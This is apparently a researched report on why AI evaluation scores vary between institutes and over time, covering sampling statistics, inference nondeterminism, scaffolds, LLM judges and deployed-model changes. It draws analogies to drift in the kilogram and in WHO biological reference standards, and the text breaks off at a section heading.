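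*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who has the authority and resources for independent evaluation. It codes the documented role of all ten members in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but according to the records, Singapore ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any of the three exercises.

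Adan and colleagues argue that members can gain a say in the design of tests without the means to test anything themselves. They note that the automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the institutes best placed to notice such failures had the least control over the judges. Their evidence comes from published documents, so some institutes may have had roles that were not recorded. The documents also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Canada is a rich country, which suggests that lack of money is not the only reason some members didn't run them.

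A laboratory in a collaborative study normally runs tests that others designed. Adan and colleagues call this "execution without design" when an institute does it, as the EU AI Office did in the cyber strand. The network's language tests mostly reversed this arrangement, with many members translating prompts and scoring responses while one member ran the models. This is a sensible way to share language skills, but it measures differences between annotators better than differences between laboratories.

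Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise as of October 2026. The network has since produced written guidance, and AISI says members will next work on best practices for testing agents. If all ten members repeatedly ran one fixed protocol on the same model, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of their averages would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the calculated value. That interval is wide, but much narrower than the pilot's interval with three members.

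## Controlled experiments on what changes an AI model's score

When two institutes get different scores for the same model, they have usually used different prompts, tools, computers and judges at once. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and keeping the rest fixed. Scores still vary somewhat when all of them are kept fixed.

### Chance in the items and chance in the answers

Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 items right, a score of 90%. If the items are drawn at random from a much larger pool, the standard uncertainty is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.6 points either way.

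This formula holds only if the items are independent, and in many tests they aren't. Reading tests have several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the uncertainty using a method from the social sciences that accounts for such groups. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the uncertainty rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled.

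For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (group size − 1) × correlation,

where the correlation measures how alike the scores within a group are. If the 500 items were really 100 harmful requests, each disguised in five ways, and the correlation were 0.5, the factor would be 3. The margin would widen from 2.6 points to 2.6 × √3, or about 4.6.

A model's answers also vary, because it normally chooses each token partly at random. For n items and K runs, Miller splits the variance of the score like this:

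variance = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n.

Repeating the test reduces only the variance within items. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, four runs halve the total variance, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this scatter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software for an agent to fix. They ran the whole set ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, tools and temperature. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for random items gives a total standard deviation of 2.1 points at that score, so about half the variance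 came from the agent's inconsistency and half from the choice of items. Averaging ten runs lowers the total to about 1.6 points, and more runs would reduce it only slightly.

Comparing two models on the same items helps more, because hard items tend to be hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of 164 programming problems on which the models score about 50%. If only the averages are compared, a gap must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models item by item reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. But earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

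### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

A model with no randomness that always got the same 450 of 500 items right would score exactly 90% on those items, with no sampling error, but its score on the wider population of similar items would still be uncertain by 2.6 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy".

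NIST's *New Report* summarises an analysis of 22 leading models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). It explains that the usual formula gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions, but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. Reporting a refusal rate on a named list requires only benchmark accuracy, whereas a claim about harmful requests in general requires generalized accuracy and an argument that the list resembles a random draw from those requests.

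The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which belong to the same family as the method the institutes used for their cyber tests. These models treat item difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. They often give narrower margins of error than simple averaging because they use the whole pattern of results.

The variation in scores had different sources in two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, on which the tested AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder for them than others. On logical arguments, they were less consistent on each question, but the questions differed less in difficulty. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task and from repeating runs of the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little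 to do with how hard the questions were for the AI models.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

### Why temperature zero doesn't give identical answers

Runs of a model at temperature zero differ in practice, even though the model always chooses its most probable token. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

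A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that the size of the batch changes the order in which the server adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

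Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were the same. The fix makes the server slower, and in a test with a smaller model it took 42 seconds instead of 26.

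Different wording does not necessarily change the score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On 30 competition maths problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations, partly because each problem was worth 3.3 points. On 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 points for the same model and 1.6 for another that also reasons at length. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers nearly eliminated the differences but doubled the memory and time needed.

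The two groups explain the rounding differently. Yuan and colleagues suggest that parallel processors finish in a varying order. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for the calculations in a typical language model, having repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip with identical results. Both agree that batch size matters. An institute can control batch size if it runs the model itself, but usually not if it uses a company's server.

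Temperature zero can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at zero, and its scores varied just as much between runs at either temperature. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce this variation. If the institute uses a normal temperature, rounding differences mostly add randomness that averages out over repeated runs.

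### Prompts, tools and computing resources

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four common software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, which give the model different instructions and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 198 questions, the sampling margin is about 6 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of a few points.

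The scaffold, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools, matters much more. Epoch AI found that changing it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Bjarnason and colleagues' results contain an even larger difference:

| Model | Nano-agent scaffold | R2E-Gym scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

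DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 look equally good with R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it, but Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent. This is a failure of commutability. If an institute used DeepSWE-preview as its reference model, changing the scaffold would move that model's score by only 3 points, which would give the institute no warning that Devstral-2's score had moved by almost 29.

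The computer an agent works on also affects its score. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran the Terminal-Bench 2.0 test with six levels of computing resources, and scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous levels. Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, the extra resources made the test easier, because agents solved tasks they previously couldn't. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers set the time, memory and processing power for each task after trying it with ample resources.

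The token limit can also cause failures. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly, so a lower limit cuts off some of its answers. But a higher limit doesn't always help, as the institutes found in their cyber tests.

Faulty tasks affect every institute that uses them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but their ranking barely changed.

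### Hosting and quantisation

Several companies may host the same open model, and some quantise it, storing its internal numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Unlike a change in batch size, this alters the model itself, so averaging repeated runs will not remove any loss of ability.

Epoch AI ran the same models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs each. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that scores for one new model, GLM-4.6, ranged from about 80% to below 40%. Much of this spread was unrelated to the model's ability, because some hosts rejected requests or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers after up to three retries. In another case, a host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

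The experiment therefore shows how far off a careless tester's score could be, but not how much quantisation contributes. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same machines at two levels of precision.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends trying a few items first and investigating any large difference from published scores. This works like a system suitability test, as long as the published scores are correct.

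### Changing the judge

*CyclicJudge* (2026) compares three sources of variation in scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations: the scenario, randomness in the answers and the harshness of the judge. The scenario caused the most variation in scores for single answers, but the judge's harshness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the overall score under the default design. Averaging over many scenarios reduces the variation from the first two sources but not from the judge's harshness.

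Judges also disagree about which answers deserve higher scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models rated the same texts, and differences between the texts explained on average only 34.4% of the variation in ratings. The rest came from some models giving higher ratings overall and from models disagreeing about particular texts.

If a judge is equally harsh towards every AI model it grades, the harshness cancels when an evaluator compares their scores. If it favours one model's style, it does not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes adding items as futile against this kind of error. In simplified form, the smallest difference between two AI models that a test can reliably detect is

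1.96 × √(2 × (V(items) / n + V(judge) / J)),

where V(items) is the variance from items and answers, n the number of items, V(judge) the variance in how judges favour particular models, and J the number of judges. If judges' preferences have a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with one judge cannot reliably detect a difference below 5.5 points, even with a million items. Four judges would reduce that to 2.8 points, but only if they don't share the same preferences.

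### An uncertainty budget for one score

An evaluator could list and combine the uncertainties in an AI score as a chemist does for a tablet assay. Keller and colleagues at NIST still consider the method an open question, but the experiments suggest a way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates sources of uncertainty that average out, such as test items, equivalent wordings and repeated runs, from choices such as temperature and scoring method. Evaluators should report the effect of each such choice alongside the score unless they average over several alternatives.

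An invented refusal test uses the 500 prompts in 100 groups described earlier. The institute tries five equivalent wordings of the instructions, runs the test once with each, and uses one judge.

With grouped prompts, a single run that scores 90% has a standard uncertainty of 2.3 points. If run-to-run scatter contributes 0.8 points, the choice of prompts contributes √(2.3² − 0.8²), or 2.2 points. Averaging five runs reduces the scatter to 0.8 / √5, or 0.4 points. If scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, averaging over five wordings reduces the uncertainty from wording to 0.7 points.

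To check the judge, people regrade 400 randomly chosen responses. The judge counts 5% of them as refusals when the people do not, and the people count another 2% as refusals when the judge does not. The institute therefore subtracts the difference of 3 points from the judge's figure of 93%. This correction has its own uncertainty of √((0.07 − 0.03²) / 400), or 1.3 points.

| Source | Standard uncertainty (points) | Effect of a strict protocol |
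|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | 2.2 | None on claims about harmful requests in general |
| Random answers and rounding | 0.4 | Smaller with more runs |
| Wording of instructions | 0.7 | Removed if everyone uses one wording |
| Judge's errors, after correction | 1.3 | The same judge for everyone, but not a correct one |
| Combined | 2.7 | |
| Temperature, scaffold, host, choice of judge | Reported as separate scores | Fixed where the institute controls them |

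The result is 90%, plus or minus about 5 points, which is twice the margin from the simple formula. Even unlimited runs would hardly narrow this margin, but doubling the number of groups would reduce it to a little over 4 points.

Institutes that follow a strict protocol agree because they use the same wording, tools, limits and judge. The protocol cannot hold constant what a company controls on its own servers, such as batch size or quantisation, so institutes testing a closed model can only record the host and date and repeat the test. Using one wording also narrows what the score means, so the institute can drop the 0.7 from its uncertainty budget only if it reports the score as the refusal rate under that wording.

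### When the same protocol suits one model better

A fixed protocol may suit some models badly. If a protocol had required R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 would have scored 34.9%, and every institute might have confirmed that figure even though the model could solve 63.5% of the tasks. In a test of a dangerous ability, such an underestimate could lead a government to treat a capable model as harmless.

The network's guidance separates scoring from generation. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may need to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. For agents, Epoch AI similarly recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and the leading commercial products for finding the limits of the models' abilities.

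Tailoring the set-up also introduces bias, because a team that adjusts the prompt until the score rises may only be fitting it to the test items. The network therefore advises evaluators to tune on some items and report results on others, and suggests reserving 20% to 30% for the final test. If an institute reserved 125 of its 500 items, the simple sampling margin for a score of 90% would double from 2.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

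Institutes could report both a standard score and a best-effort score. The standard score would show whether their set-ups agree, while the best-effort score would be a better measure of the danger. The best-effort score would also depend on the team's skill, so a protocol would have to specify how much time and computing each team may use for elicitation.

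## Long-term records of drift in physical and biological standards

Experiments that vary a prompt or a scaffold take days or weeks, so researchers can usually treat their reference as fixed. But laboratories may rely on a standard for decades, and it can change in that time. The longest record of such change is for the kilogram.

### The kilogram and its copies

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single object, the International Prototype of the Kilogram. The BIPM keeps this platinum-iridium cylinder and six official copies in a vault that takes three keys to open, and member states have copies of their own. Because the prototype defined the unit, its mass was exactly one kilogram even if it gained or lost material. If it had lost a milligram, the mass of everything else, expressed in kilograms, would have increased slightly.

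Davis (2003) recounts in *The SI unit of mass* that the founders matched the prototype kilogram to an older platinum kilogram, which lost about 0.43 milligrams in the 58 years to 1939.

The BIPM could look for change only by comparing the prototype with its copies, and it rarely did so. NIST's *Kilogram* lists rounds of checks in 1899–1911, 1939–1953 and 1988–1992. By the third round, most of the official copies had gained about 50 micrograms relative to the prototype in a century, or 50 parts in a billion. Of 27 other cylinders in that round, 22 also seemed to have gained mass relative to it.

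A weighing gives only the difference between two masses. The copies might have gained 50 micrograms, the prototype might have lost 50, or both might have changed. The agreement among the copies doesn't prove that the prototype changed, because most of them came from a later batch of metal and could have aged in the same way. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for either a steady gain or a steady loss.

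The trend was uncertain because it relied on at most three measurements of each official copy, and nobody had recorded how much mass the cleaning in 1946 removed. In 2014 the BIPM took the prototype out again. At 50 micrograms a century, the official copies should have gained about another 11 micrograms since the previous round, but *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reported an average change of only 1 microgram. Either the divergence had stopped or part of it had come from the way earlier staff cleaned and weighed the cylinders.

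### Wear that nobody noticed

The same campaign revealed a larger problem in the BIPM's working standards, the cylinders it had used for everyday calibrations while the prototype stayed in its safe. All of them had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms since 1992. The unit the BIPM passed on to other countries was therefore off by 35 micrograms, although the BIPM had estimated the unit's uncertainty at 7 micrograms.

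BIPM staff had regularly compared the working standards with one another and had seen some of them drift relative to others, but had missed the loss they all shared. If three cylinders lose 30, 40 and 50 micrograms, comparing them shows differences of 10 and 20 micrograms, but the 30 micrograms that all three lost cancels out. The most heavily used cylinders had lost the most, so Stock suspected that weighing had worn them down.

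Comparisons between countries had not exposed the error either. BIPM's *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (July 2014) cited the agreement among national institutes as evidence that mass measurements were uniform worldwide. On average, the institutes were within 10 micrograms of the BIPM. But their kilograms traced back to the BIPM's, so they could agree with it while the shared unit was wrong.

The BIPM committed to correcting the certificates it issued from 2003 to 2013. The international committee for mass, CCM (2015), advised national institutes to consider which of their customers needed to know. Few of those customers can have needed such accuracy, because the institutes' stated uncertainties at one kilogram ranged from 28 to 1,850 micrograms.

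### A constant in place of a cylinder

On 20 May 2019, the Planck constant, a fixed number from quantum physics, replaced the prototype as the basis of the kilogram. CCM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021) describes two ways to get from the constant to a mass. In a Kibble balance, a current flows through a coil in a magnetic field, and the resulting force holds up the object. The laboratory then moves the coil through the same field and measures the voltage this produces. The two steps give

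m × g = I × B × l and U = v × B × l,

where m is the mass, g the acceleration of gravity, I the current, B the strength of the field, l the length of the wire, U the voltage and v the coil's speed. Combining them removes B and l:

m = I × U / (g × v).

Quantum effects link the current and voltage to the Planck constant, so the laboratory needs no other weight for comparison. The second method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. Each repeating cell of the crystal contains eight atoms, so the number of atoms is eight times the sphere's volume divided by the cell's volume.

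The new definition cannot drift, but the experiments still disagree. In a 2024 comparison, ten institutes' results ranged from 51 micrograms below the BIPM's maintained unit to almost 10 above it, some with large uncertainties. National institutes therefore use an agreed consensus value instead of their own results. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, express it as a mass for the old prototype:

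| In force from | Mass of the old prototype | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 1 kg | 10 micrograms |
| February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 micrograms | 20 micrograms |
| March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 micrograms | 20 micrograms |
| March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 micrograms | 20 micrograms |

This table does not show that the prototype is losing mass. The comparisons of 2019, 2021 and 2024 gave reference values of 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 micrograms below the maintained unit, which on their own would suggest a gain. Their average is 14.9 micrograms, but the committee limited the latest change to 5 micrograms to keep the value steady. All these differences are smaller than the uncertainty.

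Laboratories still use metal cylinders to maintain the kilogram between comparisons. The BIPM reports a typical calibration uncertainty of 5 micrograms relative to the old prototype and 21 micrograms relative to the consensus value. The smaller figure excludes any error in the prototype's own mass.

### Units that depend on an ampoule

Biological medicines cannot be measured against a physical constant such as the Planck constant. According to *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases*, their standards go back to diphtheria antitoxin. French producers made it successfully in horses, but the product of an English attempt was ineffective. Paul Ehrlich proposed comparing every batch with a standard antitoxin and expressing the result in units. The League of Nations began providing international standards in the 1920s, and WHO later took over.

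The size of an International Unit is arbitrary, so WHO could assign 1,000 units or 100 to the first ampoule of a standard. When the ampoules run low, laboratories test the old standard and its replacement side by side at several dilutions. If 0.95 millilitres of the new solution has the same effect as 1 millilitre of the old, which contains 1,000 units, the new solution contains about 1,053 units per millilitre (1,000 / 0.95). Any error in that comparison carries over into the size of the unit.

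These errors accumulate. If each replacement adds an independent error of 3%, four replacements add

√(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 6%.

If every study instead erred by 3% in the same direction, the errors would compound to 1.03⁴, or nearly 13%.

Each calibration step down to a laboratory's own standard also adds uncertainty. *Development and validation of a pseudotyped virus neutralization assay* describes how researchers calibrated plasma pooled from Lassa fever survivors against the WHO standard. Six runs gave 31.8 units per millilitre, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.6 to 36.6, or about 15% either way.

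### Replacing a clotting reagent

Thromboplastin, a reagent that makes blood plasma clot, has one of the better-documented series of replacements. Doctors use it to adjust the dose of vitamin K antagonists, drugs that prevent blood clots but cause bleeding if the dose is too high. Reagents differ in sensitivity, so laboratories convert the clotting time to an International Normalized Ratio (INR):

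INR = (patient's clotting time / normal clotting time)^ISI,

where the ISI, or international sensitivity index, describes the reagent. The ISI is not an International Unit, but WHO passes it from one standard to the next in much the same way.

The series began in 1976 with a human thromboplastin whose ISI was 1.0 by definition. Standards from human, rabbit and cattle tissue followed. *Defining a metrologically traceable and sustainable calibration hierarchy of international normalized ratio* (van den Besselaar, Stavelin and colleagues, 2024) explains that standards in the third, fourth and fifth generations each got their value by comparison with two or three predecessors. WHO averaged the results, so any bias between the human and rabbit standards passed into the next generation of both.

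Van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026) report in *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization standard* that the gap between the two lines of standards widened with each replacement, and that the uncertainty grew. When the fifth human standard replaced its predecessor, INRs from one commercial reagent changed by 4.3% between two British surveys, in line with predictions, and a doctor who saw only the numbers might have mistaken this for a change in patients' blood.

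The thromboplastin standards seem to have drifted because of the way WHO assigned their values. Decay of the reagents probably wasn't the cause, since two of the earlier standards had kept stable values for 38 months at −20, −70 and −150 °C. The BIPM's cylinders, by contrast, wore down in use.

For the sixth standard, van der Helm and colleagues used only the human line. Eight trained operators in four laboratories timed the clotting by hand, and each laboratory used fresh plasma from 20 healthy people and 60 patients. The operators' ISI values ranged from 1.04 to 1.12. For a patient whose plasma takes 2.5 times as long as normal to clot, these extremes give INRs of 2.6 and 2.8.

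The average ISI was 1.08, and the operators' values had a CV of 2.8%, compared with 3.5% to 6.5% in an earlier study of two candidate standards. Averaging the eight operators' values reduces the random error to 2.8% / √8, or about 1%, but this figure excludes any bias the sixth standard inherits from the fifth. WHO accepted the new standard in October 2025.

### When the sample does not behave like blood

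The same study shows what poor commutability can do. Alongside fresh plasma, the operators tested freeze-dried plasma, which is easier to store and ship. The old and new thromboplastins, once calibrated on fresh plasma, gave similar INRs for it. For three freeze-dried samples from patients on the drugs, they disagreed:

| Freeze-dried sample | INR with fifth standard | INR with sixth standard |
|---|---|---|
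| B | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| C | 3.34 | 2.82 |
| D | 5.39 | 4.11 |

If the team had relied on the freeze-dried samples, it would have assigned an International Sensitivity Index (ISI) of 1.24 instead of 1.08. The resulting international normalized ratios (INRs) would have been wrong by 11% to 20%, exceeding WHO's 10% limit. The coefficient of variation between operators for that ISI was only 3%, so they would have agreed closely on a wrong value.

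Disagreement over a standard can have other causes. *Performance and comparability of laboratory methods for measuring ferritin concentrations* cites a study in which 52 laboratories measured serum containing WHO's standards for ferritin, an iron-storing protein. Three automated methods gave results between 104% and 129% of the expected amount for the first standard. The methods may have responded differently to the standard than to patients' blood, or they may have been miscalibrated. Testing patients' samples alongside the standard would help distinguish these explanations.

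Measurement errors can also come from something other than the standard or the reagent, such as the tube that holds the sample. *Putting the patient first* (Cobbaert, 2019) describes a Dutch hospital whose INRs were consistently lower than those of the local thrombosis service. The hospital had to postpone about 3% of planned heart rhythm corrections because the patients' INRs appeared too low. When three laboratories tested portions of the same plasma, their average INRs differed by up to 14%. The main cause was magnesium from the rubber stoppers of the blood tubes. With another brand of tube, the differences were at most about 5%.

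### Defences against drift

Good storage slows the decay of a standard. The sixth thromboplastin standard consists of more than 23,000 sealed ampoules, which its custodian keeps at −20 °C. Accelerated degradation tests, which generally involve storing some ampoules at higher temperatures to see how fast they deteriorate, gave acceptable results. Laboratories will also monitor the standard over the coming years.

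WHO does not give the standard an expiry date. A date would protect users from slow decay, but it would also force WHO to replace the standard, and each replacement adds a calibration error. Omitting the date makes sense for a stable material, but less so for USP's prednisone tablets, which change as they age and need new limits for each lot.

Van den Besselaar and colleagues propose keeping the primary standard in reserve and using it only to calibrate successive batches of a secondary one. The tenth batch would then be one calibration step from the primary standard instead of ten. If each step added an independent error of 3%, the tenth batch's error would be 3% instead of about 9.5% (√10 × 3%). This advantage lasts only as long as the primary standard, which van der Helm and colleagues expect to be at least 20 years for thromboplastin. Institutes could likewise calibrate each replacement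 for an AI reference model against the original, if they could still run it.

Retained samples and overlapping lots let laboratories test the old and new standards on the same material. Without an overlap, a laboratory whose results rise after a changeover cannot easily tell whether the standard or its patients have changed.

To detect wear, the BIPM now uses its 12 working standards at different rates. It uses three once every five years, after cleaning, another three once a year, and the other six for routine calibrations. If the routine standards lose mass through handling, comparing them with the rarely used ones should reveal the loss. The BIPM also maintains an ensemble of standards made from different materials, which are less likely to change in the same way.

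Medicines can drift too, especially when several companies make versions of the same drug. In 2019, WHO established a standard for the antibody adalimumab, with a separate unit for each biological activity measured. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* (Wadhwa, Bird and colleagues, 2021) presents the standard as a way to limit divergence between products. Separate units help because a product could lose one activity and keep another.

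### When every copy changes together

Long records reveal relative change well, and patterns of use can indicate its cause, as they did for the BIPM's worn cylinders. Comparisons between copies cannot detect a change that affects every copy equally. The BIPM found its 35-microgram error only because it had kept the prototype out of use for 22 years.

The prototype and its official copies might also have changed together. The BIPM still keeps them under the old conditions partly because comparisons with the Planck constant could eventually show such a change. But if the prototype were losing 50 micrograms a century, the loss would take 40 years just to equal the present uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

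Biological standards usually have no outside reference of this kind. If every ampoule of a hormone standard lost 10% of its activity but kept its assigned value, manufacturers who matched their product to it would supply 10% less activity for the same number of units. Laboratories using the standard would still agree with one another. Heating some of the ampoules might reveal that the hormone was unstable, but it could not show how much activity had been lost before the first measurement.

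## Changes in deployed AI models, and frozen models as reference standards

A company can change an AI model in an afternoon, on purpose or by accident, and keep selling it under the same name, whereas a hormone in an ampoule loses activity slowly and without anyone deciding to change it.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to measure such changes in chatbots, now serves mainly as a warning about method. It compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. For the first draft, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal.

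All 500 numbers in the study were prime. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Neither version actually did the divisions. Its broader complaint was that the study confused capability with behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, while later fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, affects which capabilities it displays.

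The revised paper includes both kinds of number and reports a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%, about what a coin toss would give. It attributes part of the fall to GPT-4 becoming less willing to reason step by step when asked. This change in behaviour would still matter to a tester, because an institute using the same prompt in March and June would have got two different scores, and behaviour is what a propensity test measures.

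The study also compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different versions, so it could not show whether a model changes while its version name stays the same.

### Two episodes at Anthropic

Better evidence on that question comes from Anthropic, which has twice published accounts of its own faults. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September 2025 and a second from 26 August to 5 September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults in all: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) cites the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers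 quality intentionally.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Even faults this frequent can be hard to see in a score. Suppose a model normally refuses 90% of harmful requests but only 70% when a fault affects it. With 16% of requests affected, its refusal rate drops to 86.8%, a fall only slightly larger than the sampling margin of a 500-item test. With 3% affected, the rate drops by 0.6 points, which is too little to notice.

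The second episode, in March and April 2026, involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. The company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Then a bug made the software discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for over an hour. Finally, the company added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

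Anthropic had tested that last change for several weeks and found no loss of quality. When it later used a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop. By 20 April it had reversed or fixed all three changes.

The API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the models, was unaffected throughout. An institute testing through the API would have found nothing wrong while people using the product got worse results. An institute reporting a safety score for "Claude" would therefore have to specify whether it tested through the API or the product.

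### Monitoring models from outside

Few companies publish accounts like these, so researchers have looked for cheap ways to detect changes themselves. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for its next token, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour and checked whether the average log probabilities had changed. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

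The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where one company serves one model, for over four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of ten companies, and none at OpenAI. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A large share was to be expected, because about 80% of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models. Of the companies the researchers asked about earlier changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

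The suspected changes were not necessarily important. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. The method also cannot distinguish a change in weights from a change in hardware.

Many APIs do not report probabilities, so the 2026 paper uses only the returned text. It searches for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie, and one of the tokens then stops appearing in the answers. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. In one case, the host had switched models. According to its public log, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 29 January 2026 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters.

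Together with the Anthropic episodes, these studies show how many parts of a service can change:

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| The whole model | Together AI's redirection of Mistral-7B |
| System prompt | Three incidents with xAI's Grok on X in 2025; Claude Code's word limit |
| Default settings | Claude Code's reasoning effort |
| Software that manages the conversation | Claude Code's discarded reasoning |
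| Routing between servers | Anthropic's 2025 faults |
| Hardware | A switch that the host Parasail confirmed in December 2025, after a machine failed |

A company can also change the tools an agent may use, or the safety filters that check requests and answers separately from the model. A test that sends only the letter "x" probably wouldn't detect either change.

### What counts as the same model

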